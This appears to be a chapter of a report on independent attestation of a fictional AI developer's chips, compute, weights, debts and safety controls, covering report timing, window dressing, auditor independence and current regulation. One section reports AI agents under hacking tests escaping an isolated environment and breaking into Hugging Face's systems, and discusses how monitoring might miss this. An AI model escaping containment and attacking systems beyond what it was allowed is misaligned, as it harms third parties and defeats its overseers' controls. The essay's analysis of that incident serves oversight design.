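Larkmoor's attester counts the company's chips on 31 December, and a bank reads the report in March. Even if the count was accurate, Larkmoor could have sold 5,000 chips in January. How much the bank can still rely on the report depends on how fast the facts change and whether anyone would tell the bank if they did.

The latest published figures can be as old as the interval between reports plus the time it takes to prepare one. If an annual report takes two months to prepare, its figures are two months old when it appears and 14 months old just before the next one. If a quarterly report takes six weeks, its figures go from six weeks old to about 19.

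### What a developer can do between observations

| Kind of report | What the attester examines | What Larkmoor could do unseen |
|---|---|---|
| On one date | The position on 31 December | Rent extra chips for the last week of the year |
| On a period | Records and samples from the whole quarter | Keep something out of the records, or hide a bad week in a good average |
| Event-triggered | The position after an event on an agreed list | Stay just below the trigger, or call the event something else |
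| Continuous monitoring | Whatever the meters and logs record | Work where there are no meters, or ignore the alerts |

A report on a period covers more days but can hide what happened on any one of them. Larkmoor could average 100,000 chips over a quarter by running 60,000 for the first half and 140,000 for the second, and a regulator would want to know about the 140,000. Periods can also have gaps between them. If one SOC 2 report ends in June and the next begins in September, no accountant has examined July and August. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", signed by the company rather than the accountant, stating that nothing important has changed.

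Event-triggered reports depend on somebody noticing the event and admitting that it requires a report. Continuous monitoring, which the highest AI Assurance Levels require, reduces that problem, but only at sites where monitoring equipment is installed. For example, a meter at Larkmoor's northern data centre does not record activity at its southern one.

### Proof of reserves in 2022

Cryptocurrency companies have tried reporting their holdings frequently, with mixed results. An exchange holds coins for its customers much as a bank holds deposits. In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed after billions of dollars of customers' money had gone to a trading firm with the same main owner. Other exchanges then published "proof of reserves" reports to reassure their customers.

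These reports were good evidence that the coins existed. Coins are much easier to verify than chips, because anyone can read the balance at an address on a public ledger, and an exchange can prove that it controls the address by signing a message with the secret key.

However, many of the reports listed only assets. If an exchange proves that it has $10 billion in coins and owes its customers $9 billion, they may feel safe, but if it also owes a lender $3 billion, it is $2 billion short. Some exchanges also published a hash of all customer balances that let each customer check that the total included their own. An exchange could still leave out customers who were unlikely to check, and the total did not include debts to lenders. Having the key to the coins did not prove ownership either, because an exchange could borrow coins for the day.

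Mazars, an international accounting firm, produced the best-known of these reports for Binance, the largest exchange. Mazars compared the bitcoin Binance held with the bitcoin it owed customers on one day in November 2022. The holdings came to about 97% of the debt, or 101% after counting bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers against other collateral. The work was an agreed-upon procedures engagement, so Mazars gave no opinion, and it did not examine the rest of Binance's finances. A customer could easily take the 101% to mean that Binance was solvent.

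Within weeks Mazars suspended this work for all its digital-currency clients, citing concern about how the public understood the reports. Armanino, an American firm that had audited FTX's US arm, reportedly left the business too. A firm's fee for a narrow report is small compared with the damage to its reputation if readers treat the report as an audit and the client then fails. In March 2023 the PCAOB warned investors that such reports are not audits and may not reveal whether a company has borrowed the assets or used them for something else the next day.

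A list of Larkmoor's chips without its leases and liens would mislead a lender in the same way.

### Monthly reports under the GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates American issuers of payment stablecoins, digital coins meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold reserves, such as bank deposits and short-term government debt, so that it can buy the coins back. Each month it must publish how many coins are outstanding and what the reserves consist of. The monthly report therefore shows a liability as well as assets, whereas many of the 2022 reports omitted liabilities.

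The Act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a public accounting firm registered with the PCAOB to examine each month-end report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that the report is accurate. Accountants normally use "examination" for work that gives reasonable assurance, but the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, notes in *Audit in Action* that these examinations are distinct from an audit and that the requirement may need clarifying.

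The monthly report does not list an issuer's other debts. These debts matter less than they did at the exchanges, because the Act gives coin holders priority if the issuer becomes insolvent and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), restricts how the issuer may use its reserves. Larkmoor's lenders have no such protection unless they negotiate it.

In March 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed detailed rules (available on GovInfo). Under these rules, an issuer would publish its month-end figures, with the accounting firm's examination, by noon on the last day of the following month. The figures for 31 January would appear by 28 February and remain the latest until 31 March, when they would be 59 days old.

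That is a long time for reserves, since the OCC found that the largest one-day withdrawals from stablecoin issuers had been around 10%. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below a dollar on news that $3.3 billion of its reserves was stuck at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The next month-end was three weeks away. The proposal would therefore also require an issuer to notify the OCC on any day its reserves fell below the required minimum, and to stop issuing new coins until it had made up the shortfall. After 15 consecutive business days below the minimum, it would have to start selling its reserves and redeeming the coins. An executive who knowingly certified a false report could face criminal penalties.

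The agencies missed their July 2026 deadline for final rules (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). The OCC issued its final rule on 21 October. The rule largely keeps the proposed framework and takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the Act (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026). The Federal Reserve published its proposal only in late September (Campbell, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, 2026), and in early November it and several other agencies had not finished their rules.

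The OCC's final rule sets a different frequency for each purpose. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework for Payment* lists weekly confidential reports to the OCC, monthly reports on reserves and quarterly reports on an issuer's finances. Issuers with more than $50 billion of coins outstanding must also have annual audited accounts, even if they are not listed companies. A separate bill, the CLARITY Act, would add a yearly attestation of issuers' controls over their reserves, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted*. Larkmoor could combine frequencies in a similar way, with a weekly file for its regulator and a less frequent, more thoroughly checked report for everyone else. But no issuer has yet worked under the OCC's final rule, so the design is unproven.

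A fixed schedule can itself change behaviour, as the law firm Dechert noted in *GENIUS Act*. The OCC did not want issuers to withdraw surplus reserves based on their own unexamined figures. Dechert warned that withdrawals might therefore cluster just after each monthly report, when the reserves would have looked strongest.

### Dressing up for a known date

Accountants call it window dressing when a company arranges its affairs to look better on the reporting date. New York's attorney general described two examples in a 2021 settlement with Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, and Bitfinex, an exchange with the same management. In September 2017, Bitfinex moved $382 million into Tether's bank account on the morning an accounting firm checked it. In November 2018, Tether published a bank's letter confirming its reserves, and the next day began transferring hundreds of millions of dollars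 to Bitfinex. The companies did not admit wrongdoing.

Larkmoor could do the same with chips. Suppose it normally has 90,000 and rents another 10,000 for the last 14 days of a 90-day quarter. On 31 December it can truthfully claim to have the use of 100,000. Its average for the quarter is much lower:

90,000 + (10,000 × 14 ÷ 90) ≈ 91,600

A developer could also hide debt for a few days around the reporting date, just as it could temporarily add chips. The investment bank Lehman Brothers treated some short-term loans as sales, which took about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. It reversed the deals within days, and went bankrupt that September. Larkmoor could do something simpler by repaying $500 million of a $900 million credit line on 30 December and borrowing it again on 4 January. The attester could catch this from the interest. At 8% a year, a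 $900 million debt costs $18 million a quarter, but the $400 million that Larkmoor reports would cost only $8 million.

Surprise dates make window dressing expensive, because Larkmoor would have to keep the extra chips all the time. For anything that leaves reliable records, such as bank balances or electricity use, the attester can choose the date after it has passed. In January it might ask for the records of 11 November, a date Larkmoor had no reason to prepare for.

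Random visits work less well against a short secret project. A tenth of Larkmoor's 100,000 chips, treated as H100s at 40% utilisation, could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days. If the attester visited on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit fell during the run would be:

1 − (1 − 29/365)^4 ≈ 28%

Twelve visits would raise the chance that an inspector arrives during the run to 63%, and 37 visits would raise it to 95%. The inspector would also have to recognise the run. A continuous record is therefore better than frequent visits for checking compute use.

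Simultaneous counts should cover debts and leases as well as chips at separate sites. If the attester lists the chips on 31 December and the rental contracts three weeks later, the contract for the 10,000 extra chips may have ended by then. It also helps if rival developers report on the same date. Otherwise a cloud company could rent the same chips to Larkmoor in December and to a competitor in January, and both would count them.

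A roll-forward connects one report to the next. Larkmoor's attester starts with the 90,000 chips in September's report, adds 12,000 arrivals, subtracts 2,000 disposals and gets 100,000. This matches the count, but the list of arrivals shows that 10,000 chips came in the second half of December, so the attester would read the contract to find out how long Larkmoor will have them. After a surprise count in November, the attester can also roll the figure forward to the year-end without a second full count, provided the records of deliveries and disposals have passed their own tests.

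### Letting a conclusion lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a developer as often as it tends to change. A company's governance, safety culture and general security change slowly, so auditors might examine them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, model releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest, such as the behaviour of the public service and its configuration. A part that changes slowly may still need frequent checks if an error in it would be very dangerous.

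They also propose that each conclusion should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they fail. For a tested model, the assumptions might be its version, its safety settings and the way customers reach it. If Larkmoor switched off a safety filter, the certificate would automatically be downgraded until somebody had reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an approved organisation must seek an amendment if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Certificates could also have an expiry date.

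A lapsed report, unlike a withdrawn one, may have been correct for the date it covers. If Larkmoor sells 5,000 chips in January, the statement about 31 December is still true, but readers should no longer rely on it for what the company currently has. If the 5,000 chips were never there, the statement was wrong and the attester should correct or withdraw it. Readers need to know which has happened, because only an error casts doubt on the attester's work.

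The hard part is deciding which changes should make a report lapse. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large a change in a model's abilities must be. They also warn auditors against overreacting. If every software update voided the report, a developer that updated its service weekly would have 52 lapses a year, and readers would stop paying attention to them. If only a "major" change counted, the developer would have a reason to split large changes into small ones. Adding up the changes since the last report would prevent this, just as a running total of unexplained compute stops a developer from hiding a little each quarter.

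Larkmoor might not want to tell readers that its report has lapsed, so the attester should get notices directly from the cloud company, the bank and the meter operators. A monthly certification modelled on the GENIUS Act's could also require Larkmoor's chief executive to state that none of the listed events had occurred. If one had, the executive would have to disclose it or sign a false statement.

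### A calendar for Larkmoor

The intervals below are meant for a large developer whose readers include a lender and a regulator. The size limits are the materiality thresholds suggested earlier for those readers.

| Subject | Regular report | Between reports | Events that void the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A roll-forward each quarter, with two surprise counts a year | Notices of deliveries, disposals and new sites | 600 of the bank's chips go missing or fail; unlisted chips equal to 800 H100s turn up; a large rental ends |
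| Compute use | A report on each quarter, with no gaps | Continuous power readings and job logs | Unexplained work reaches 10^25 operations in 12 months; the logs have a gap long enough to hide such a run |
| Weights | An inventory each quarter and at each model release | A continuous log of copies and large transfers | One unexplained copy appears outside approved systems; a new partner receives a copy |
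| Liens | A full list of claims each quarter | A monthly search of public filings | A creditor gets a lien on the weights, or $5 million in claims ahead of the bank's; Larkmoor breaches a loan condition |
| Security controls | A report on each half-year, with no gaps | Automated alerts, and tests after major changes | An intruder or an AI system gets past a control; Larkmoor moves the weights to a system the attester has not examined |

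The most demanding entry is the gap in the job logs. Larkmoor's whole fleet could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about three days, so a weekend of missing logs would be nearly long enough for an unrecorded run of that size. The attester might still be able to fill the gap with the utility's electricity readings.

The attester should search for liens on 31 December and again in late January, before signing, because a supplier can file a lien late and still rank ahead of the bank.

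An event should normally void only the line it affects. A new lien may weaken the bank's claim, for example, but the chips are still there. Larkmoor's attester could publish a page showing whether each line of the latest report is in force, suspended during an investigation, or lapsed. Each line should also lapse automatically if the next report is more than a month late, since a developer in trouble has a reason to delay.

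Continuous logging and quarterly work would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than a large developer's. A company that rents all its chips and has no secured debt could reasonably list claims once a year and keep the quarterly schedule for its weights.

### Testing the calendar on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident on 26 August. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage in August.

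Suppose an attester had been reporting on OpenAI's controls for isolating its agents, and took two months to complete an annual report and six weeks to complete a quarterly one. Readers would have learned the following:

| Report | When it would have appeared | What it would have told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, for 2025 | End of February 2026 | How well the controls worked in 2025 |
| Annual, for 2026 | End of February 2027 | That isolation failed in July |
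| Quarterly, April to June | Mid-August 2026 | How well the controls worked before the breach, with a note about July |
| Quarterly, July to September | Mid-November 2026 | That isolation failed in July |
| Event-triggered notice | About 21 July 2026 | That the previous report had lapsed |
| Event-triggered review | Perhaps late August 2026 | What failed, and whether OpenAI had fixed it |

If reports were only annual, the one for 2025 would have remained the latest for more than seven months after the attack. The quarterly report for April to June is the most awkward case, because its conclusion might be correct for those three months but it would appear a month after the breach. Without the note, it could reassure people about controls that had already failed. Attesters should consider events up to the day they sign, so leaving the note out would be a serious mistake.

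The event-triggered notice would have come much sooner, but still about ten days after the attack began. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could not have triggered it, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. Continuous monitoring might have raised an alarm on the first day if it covered connections leaving the test environment and somebody outside the test team received the alerts. It might also have failed, since the agents had already got past one set of controls. The late-August date for the review assumes that an attester would have needed about as long as METR and Redwood did.

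The breach would have affected the other lines of the calendar differently. OpenAI would still have had the same chips and debts. The attester should have suspended the inventory of weights until someone had checked that the agents had not copied any. The compute report would have been misleading even with correct totals, because the logs could account for every chip-hour and correctly record a security test while the agents were attacking another company.

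Other developers' reports might have needed attention too. If Larkmoor had stored a private copy of its weights with Hugging Face, the disclosure on 16 July would have been enough reason to suspend Larkmoor's inventory, four days before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

The attester would also have had to review its earlier reports. If OpenAI had introduced the weakness in July, those reports could have been left unchanged, because they covered an earlier period. If the weakness had been there since January and an ordinary test would have found it, the attester would have had to consider correcting them.

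## Who chooses, pays and checks the attester

An attester that suspends Larkmoor's report in a bad week will annoy the company that probably chose it, pays its fees and decides whether to hire it again. Financial and pollution auditors have the same conflict of interest, and researchers have tested some remedies.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An attester is independent in fact if only the evidence influences its conclusion. It is independent in appearance if an outsider who knew of all its ties to Larkmoor would see no good reason to doubt that. The international code of ethics for accountants requires both, and ISAE 3000 requires attesters to follow that code or one at least as demanding. Appearance matters because readers can't observe what influenced an attester's conclusion. An attester who owned Larkmoor shares might still count the chips honestly, but the bank would have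 no way to know.

People can also lose their independence without noticing. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, published in 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described giving five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors from a large firm. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. Nobody's fee or career depended on the answer, so the bias could be stronger in real work. But colleagues review a real audit before the firm signs it, which may remove some of the bias.

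### How an attester comes to depend on a developer

The fee is the most obvious tie between an attester and the developer it checks. Under the international code, an accounting firm needs extra safeguards if one listed audit client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running, and it normally has to resign if that continues for five. Specialists in frontier AI would struggle to stay under such a limit. Six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026, and a firm that earned all its fees in equal shares from those six would get 16.7% from each.

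The hope of future work can influence an attester as much as this year's fee, especially if the attester also sells advice. It could then also be checking its own work, as it would in December if it had designed Larkmoor's inventory system in the spring.

Developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers, so an attester's staff may be examining their next employer. They may also own shares in the developer, or work for a charity whose main donor does. The developer might even buy the attester's firm. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing it, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the owners of other evaluation firms now know how much a developer might pay for one.

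A developer can also influence a report without paying anyone, by controlling the attester's access. Suppose 10 of Larkmoor's 400 engineers know about an undeclared training run. If the attester interviews 30 engineers chosen at random, it has about a 55% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If Larkmoor chooses the 30, the chance could be zero. Larkmoor could also give the attester full access and then remove unfavorable findings from the published report.

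### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on these problems comes from polluting factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

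About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them to show compliance. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then made modest cuts in pollution, averaging 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

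Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the auditors' character doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An attester counting chips also works in a different market. A small consultancy in Gujarat had less to lose than Larkmoor's attester, because Larkmoor's lenders can sue and its attester may have a valuable reputation.

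If Larkmoor's loan requires 59,000 working chips and its attester reports 59,040 one quarter and 59,025 the next, someone other than that attester should recount the chips, because both totals are barely above the minimum.

### Six remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it might work for Larkmoor | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a pool | All developers pay a levy, and the pool pays attesters a fixed fee | Somebody has to compel developers to pay, and a fixed fee rewards doing the minimum |
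| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or a group of lenders picks the attester | The attester may lack the right skills, and developers may lobby whoever does the picking |
| Rotation | A new firm takes over every five years | The new firm doesn't know the company, and there may be few candidates |
| Cooling-off periods | The attester's staff must wait a year before joining Larkmoor | Good researchers may avoid a job that limits their next one |
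| Accreditation | A recognised body tests attesters' competence and checks their ties | It says little about any one report, and can keep out newcomers |
| Public inspection | A public body re-checks a sample of attesters' work | It needs money, specialists and access to several companies' secrets |

Rotation has the most doubtful record. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that American companies were more likely to commit accounting fraud in their first three years with an auditor than later. New auditors are not necessarily the cause, since fraudulent companies may change auditors more often, but a new auditor does have more to learn. An attester seeing Larkmoor's records for the first time could easily miss that 800 chips unexplained last year were still unexplained. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, nearly all expected compulsory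 rotation to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%, though they had an interest in saying so.

American law lets a company keep the same audit firm but requires the firm's lead partner on the audit to change every five years. The European Union also requires listed companies to change firms, normally after ten years, though member states may allow longer.

The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits of US-listed companies, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. Some countries used to refuse entry to its inspectors, and in a 2016 study Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also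 manipulated profits less. Countries did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, but the two groups of auditors behaved similarly before inspections became possible.

Larkmoor's bank could choose the attester itself, without waiting for a regulator to set up a pool. Lenders that take inventory or equipment as collateral often choose the examiner and charge the borrower for the work. Under that arrangement, Larkmoor would pay but have no say in the next year's appointment. When a report is for the public, no reader can choose the attester and charge the developer, so the case for having a public body assign the attester is stronger.

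### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an Accord that borrows its structure from corporate auditing. A company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team checks whether these controls work. An independent outsider then assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers fix the problems.

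As National Law Review points out, the one-page document is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't define an independent auditor, set qualifications or require anyone to publish a report. Larkmoor could comply with the wording by hiring a firm that gets most of its income from Larkmoor and showing the result only to Larkmoor's directors. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text notes that legislators might one day make the steps compulsory.

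The Accord covers how models behave and the controls over them, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. It does not require auditors to count chips or search for liens.

### OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms that the assessors have published fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. The terms also show which ties to its assessors a developer can easily give up and which it prefers to keep.

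In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both organisations hope to do a broader assessment in early 2027. That assessment would be very valuable to a research group, and OpenAI can decide not to go ahead with it, so Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

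OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can hear disputes.

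The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because those may be the most capable ones.

Apollo has more time, as six of its people are working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms cited in the article come from the assessors.

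METR may set its own priorities within the one training run it is examining, though OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers looks much like contract work, according to thezvi.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee approached Apollo first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

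OpenAI has good reasons for some of its restrictions. It has to prevent outsiders from taking model weights, and an assessor might mistake rumor for fact. But the rule about approved contacts would make it very hard to use private interviews to look for concealment. A developer could let the assessor choose whom to interview and still protect its secrets by vetting the assessor's staff beforehand and checking the written report for confidential details.

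OpenAI has also adopted some of the usual remedies, including protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In September it had published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a chip count or a lien it would let the company fix the problem before anyone read the report. An attester should therefore state what it found on the original date as well as what the company has since corrected.

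Anthropic promised embedded evaluators first, also with employee-level access, but left open who will pick them, who will pay them and who may cut their reports. Outsiders have already published uncomfortable findings about the company. In early November METR reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing new models, and NPR says the report alarmed people who fear that companies will soon automate that work.

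### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. OpenAI told AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

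The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, replied in an open letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, and said that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext to abandon outside auditors.

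OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI announced those contracts five weeks later, which resolved the fear that it would abandon assessments altogether but not the complaint about how much access it gives.

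Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they were describing their own conduct.

This matters to an attester whoever is right. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and people in that role will say less if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. Larkmoor's contract with its attester should therefore state what employees may disclose, protect them when they stay within those limits, and send any dispute to someone outside management.

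### What the laws require

Nothing in the laws and bills below asks for a full attestation of what a developer holds and owes.

| Measure | Compute | Weights | Liens | Safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Only to decide which developers it covers | Developers describe how they secure them | No | Published framework and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Developers document the compute used in training | Developers must protect the most capable models | No | Model evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports |
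| EU code of practice | Risk-management staff must get enough of it | Detailed security measures | No | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | No | Only if the certifier's rules include them | No | Voluntary certification |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | No | No | No | Rules for the auditors themselves |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The framework must explain how the developer uses outside assessors, which is a weaker duty than having to hire one.

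Illinois SB 315 appears to go further, toward regular outside audits of whether the largest developers follow their safety frameworks. Such an audit could cover the security of model weights if the framework addresses it, but the auditor would have no reason to count a developer's chips or read its loan agreements.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, giving them a strong incentive to seek certification and an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would make auditors enrol with the state from 2027 before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. It would also create a way to report misconduct and stop auditors from taking a job with a company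 within 12 months of auditing it. The bill's duties depend on another law requiring the audit.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must record how much compute they used to train a model and give that figure to regulators on request. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Those experts would work for the Commission, so the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

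The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories bring in outside evaluators for the most capable models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. They are also supposed to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power. Of all these texts, the code comes closest to covering safety resources, but an attester couldn't test whether a company had provided "enough" unless the company put a number on it.

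### Who has the skills

| Profession | Good at | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Ownership, debts, sampling, letters from outside parties | Whether a job in the logs is really safety research |
| Security firms | Copies of weights, access controls, simulated thefts | Side letters and undisclosed guarantees |
| Model evaluators | Model behaviour, training records, claims about safety work | Invoices, liens and goods in transit |

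Larkmoor will probably need all three, plus a lawyer for the liens. ISAE 3000 allows an attester to use outside specialists, but the attester who signs keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion and must consider whether each specialist is competent and objective. An accounting firm that hired Larkmoor's former head of safety to classify Larkmoor's experiments would have a skilled specialist who was not independent.

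Even the evaluators are short of methods. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack with six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves say have much worse judgement than human researchers. Attesters will also be tempted to have AI agents analyse Larkmoor's logs. If they use Larkmoor's model, they will depend on the company in yet another way. They should use a different developer's model for at least part of the work, or re-check a sample by hand.

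Because there are so few specialists, one firm's mistake can affect several developers. ITPro names the testing company Irregular as the source of the misconfigurations that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a single firm attested all three companies' weights, a flaw in its methods would affect all three reports, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### Who answers for a wrong report

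Suppose an attester confirms that Larkmoor has 60,000 chips, the bank lends against them, and Larkmoor defaults. The bank then finds that 5,000 of the chips never existed. At distressed prices of $9,000 to $15,000 each, the bank is short $45–75 million of collateral. An attester charging $1 million a year would need at least 45 years of fees to cover that.

Larkmoor is responsible for its own false claim, but it may have no money left. Whether the bank can recover from the attester depends partly on which state's law applies. Many American courts let a reader sue for negligence if the attester knew that this reader, or a small group it belonged to, would rely on the report for a particular purpose. New York's courts have been stricter since a 1931 case in which a lender relied on a borrower's audited accounts, and they generally require some direct dealing between the accountant and the lender.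 Before lending, the bank should therefore have the attester address the report to it by name.

Shareholders may have an easier case. If Larkmoor put the attester's report in a share prospectus with the attester's consent, investors could sue over a material error without proving negligence. The attester would have to show it had investigated reasonably. SEC rules exempt auditors' reviews of unaudited quarterly accounts from this liability, but the exemption may not cover a limited-assurance report on chips, which isn't a review of accounts.

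A member of the public harmed by a stolen model would have the weakest claim, because the attester never knew that person would rely on the report, and the person probably never read it. An attester that knew its report was false would face wider liability for fraud.

A non-profit evaluator could not survive a $45 million judgment, and would probably refuse the work unless someone limited its liability. Larkmoor might offer to cover any damages. The attester should decline, because it would then have less reason to fear a mistake and would depend on Larkmoor's solvency. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if its client has agreed to indemnify it in this way. Professional insurance would be better, with a published limit so that the bank knows how much it could recover. Because the insurer would have to pay for the attester's mistakes, it would also have a reason to ask how the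 attester counted the chips.
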